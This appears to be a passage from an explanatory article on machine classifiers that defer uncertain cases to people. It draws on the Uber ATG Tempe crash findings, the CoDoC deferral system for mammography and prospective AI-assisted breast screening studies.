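| Braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, ATG's limit at the time | about 30 mph |
| Building up at 20 m/s³, ATG's limit after the crash | about 22 mph |

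Removing only the suppression would therefore have reduced the impact speed by about 9 mph. That could matter a great deal to a pedestrian, but it would not have prevented the collision, and it mattered less than the seconds lost while the system changed labels.

ATG has since removed the suppression and lets the car brake hard even when braking would only make a crash less severe. The company reported no rise in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a needless stop is less dangerous. In ATG's own simulation of the Tempe crash, its newer software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid.

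### The person who was supposed to check

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than the classifier. It found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television programme at the time. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The agency estimates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

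It also found that the company had contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and the state transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

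ATG had removed several checks that might have caught the error. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's before the crash. ATG also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever ATG's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

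Complacency is a serious problem for any scheme that sends doubtful cases to a person. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at spotting failures when failures are rare. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in a self-driving car and was used to not being needed. If the software had sounded an alert at 5.2 seconds, when the label first changed, she would have had a reason to look up. But an alert at every change of label might have sounded so often that she learned to ignore it, as hospital staff can with frequent sepsis alarms.

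### An "unknown" category is only a start

Engineers sometimes argue for a third category, "uncertain", on general safety grounds. Hassan and Kaabouch (2026) do so in *A Physics-Informed Neuro-Fuzzy Framework for Quantum Error Attribution*, for a program that judges whether a quantum computer's wrong output comes from a software bug or hardware noise. They attribute to Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, the view that modelling uncertainty is better than forcing a two-way decision that may be confidently wrong. They cite her whole book, *Engineering a Safer World*, without a page number, so it is safer to treat the claim as theirs until someone traces it to a passage. Leveson certainly proposes something broader in the book, an approach to safety based on the whole system of people, organisations and software. That approach fits Tempe well, because the software there had an "unknown"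 label but the surrounding system made it useless.

The quantum program has a milder version of the same problem. In its main test it judged 105 circuits, got 11 wrong and never answered "uncertain". Nine of the errors were bugs that left the expected output unchanged, so the measurements gave the program no reason to be uncertain. But Hassan and Kaabouch also trained it with a penalty for indecision, which applies to any probability between 20% and 80%. Designers who want a program to report uncertainty should not penalise it for doing so in training. With this penalty, if the two kinds of error carry equal weight, the program does best in training by reporting 80% when the true probability is 75%, and 57% or 43% when it is 50%.

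### Deferring to a reader who may do better

In most countries with breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) notes that the main exception to this double reading is the United States, where one reader is usual. A woman whose images look suspicious is recalled, meaning she is invited back for more tests.

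CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, developed largely at Google, decides which images a diagnostic program should handle and which it should defer to human readers. It works with an existing program and uses only that program's confidence score:

1. The developers collect past cases with the program's score, the readers' decision and the result of later biopsies.
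2. They estimate how often readers were right at each score, separately for women with and without cancer, and smooth the estimates because cancers are few.
3. They choose how much weight to give to sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and how much to specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled).
4. At each score, they compare the program's weighted result with the readers'. CoDoC defers the scores at which the readers do better.

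Suppose 1,000 women have scores in a range where the program would recall everyone, and 20 of them have cancer. If readers would recall 18 of the 20 and 180 of the other 980, deferring to them misses two cancers and spares 800 healthy women a recall. Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected case, whereas CoDoC takes into account what the reader is likely to decide.

The weights on sensitivity and specificity imply how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall. The British test set had 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. One missed cancer lowers sensitivity by 1/414, while one needless recall lowers specificity by 1/25,442. Equal weights therefore treat a missed cancer as about 61 times as bad as a needless recall.

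The table gives the results for that test set. The counts follow from the published percentages, and both CoDoC rows defer to double reading.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 280 | 992 |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 269 | 1,552 |
| CoDoC, set for fewer recalls | 68.3% | 96.9% | 283 | 789 |
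| CoDoC, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% | 294 | 1,247 |

At the setting for fewer recalls, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading, with roughly 20% fewer needless recalls. The abstract gives 25%, which does not quite fit these percentages. CoDoC also cut human readings per woman by about two-thirds, from roughly 2.1 to 0.7. At the other setting, it found 11 more cancers and recalled about 460 more healthy women, or about 40 for each extra cancer.

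Dvijotham and colleagues overstate CoDoC's performance when they write that it was more accurate than double reading even while deferring to a single reader and using only 15% of that reader's time. At the setting with that workload, CoDoC has a sensitivity of 64.4%, so it would have found about 13 fewer cancers than double reading.

Deferring to the readers can help only if they do better than the program on some cases. For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives with three of five commercial programs. With the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have achieved a significant improvement.

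### Evidence from working clinics

The CoDoC results come from old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". Live use has mostly been more cautious, with a program adding a check instead of replacing one.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), known as the GEMINI study, describes such a design. Two human readers examined every mammogram as usual, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them could see the program's result. If they decided against a recall but the program flagged the case, two or three senior readers looked again, with the suspicious areas marked. This extra review catches a kind of confident error that CoDoC was not built for, in which human readers are wrongly satisfied that a woman is healthy.

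*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) reports that, in the same kind of workflow, an additional machine reader raised early detection by 5% to 13%, with minimal effect on recalls. Double reading alone found 14 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 6.7% to 7.7% of the women screened. With a stricter setting, the extra review could be limited to fewer than 3% of cases and still find 0.5 to 1.3 more cancers per 1,000 women. Finding each additional cancer would then take at most about 23 to 60 extra reviews.

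That is modest work for a cancer found early, but it adds to the load on senior staff. If three of them review each of 30 cases per 1,000, they add 90 readings, or 4.5%, to the 2,000 that double reading already needs. Both this approach and CoDoC, with its two-thirds saving, act on doubt, but only CoDoC lets a confident program decide alone.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a recent review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, supports the view that the workflow matters as much as the program. It concludes that triage, in which a program decides how much human attention each image gets, consistently halves radiologists' workload without finding fewer cancers. Replacing the second reader with a program may just move the work to arbitration. If the program disagreed with the remaining reader on 100 of 1,000 images and three senior readers reviewed each of those, their 300 readings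 would offset part of the 1,000 saved. Roy and colleagues want sensitivity, recalls and the net number of human readings reported together, which would make such transfers visible.

### High risk is different from high uncertainty

Triage often sorts women by their risk of cancer, which can send quite different cases to human readers than sorting by uncertainty does. Suppose a programme recalls women whose chance of cancer is above 3%:

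| Chance of cancer | Sorting by risk | Sorting by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Least attention | Program decides |
| 3% | Moderate attention | Human readers decide |
| 80% | Most attention | Program recalls the woman |

The woman with an 80% chance of cancer is at high risk, but deciding to recall her is easy. The decision is hardest at 3%, where a slightly different estimate would change it. Sorting by risk makes sense for allocating scarce appointments. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (2025) describes a model for the UK that would screen the 4% of women at highest risk every year, the middle 64% every three years and the lowest 32% every four.

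Both methods give the least human attention to confident "healthy" results. If the program gives a woman with a visible tumour a 0.1% chance of cancer, sorting by risk delays her next appointment, and sorting by uncertainty means that readers don't see her images. A screening service can guard against this by sending a random sample of confident "healthy" results to readers, but the sample has to be large. If 1 in 2,000 such results is a missed cancer, readers would need to examine about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming they spot every cancer.

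### Readers who see only the hard cases

CoDoC's estimates assume that readers will interpret deferred images as they did in the past. The readers in the British data worked between 2012 and 2015 on ordinary lists, where most images were easy and no program had sorted them. A reader who gets only deferred images has fewer to read, but a larger share of them are difficult. The reader also knows that the program could not settle them, and may look more closely or recall more patients just in case.

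Even small changes of this kind could make CoDoC find fewer cancers than double reading. At the setting for fewer recalls, it found only about three more cancers than double reading, so it would find fewer if readers missed four more cancers among the deferred images than they did in the old records. Readers may also misread hard images, as they often did in the Israeli study of difficult X-rays, and deferring those images adds delay without much safety.

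How people respond to a program's opinion is also uncertain. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini write in *Calibrating Reliance* that clinicians often follow AI second opinions too readily or disregard them when they could help. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* lists the interaction between people and programs among the evidence still needed before screening services adopt AI widely. A direct test would give readers the same images with and without the message that the program was unsure, and count cancers found, needless recalls and minutes spent.
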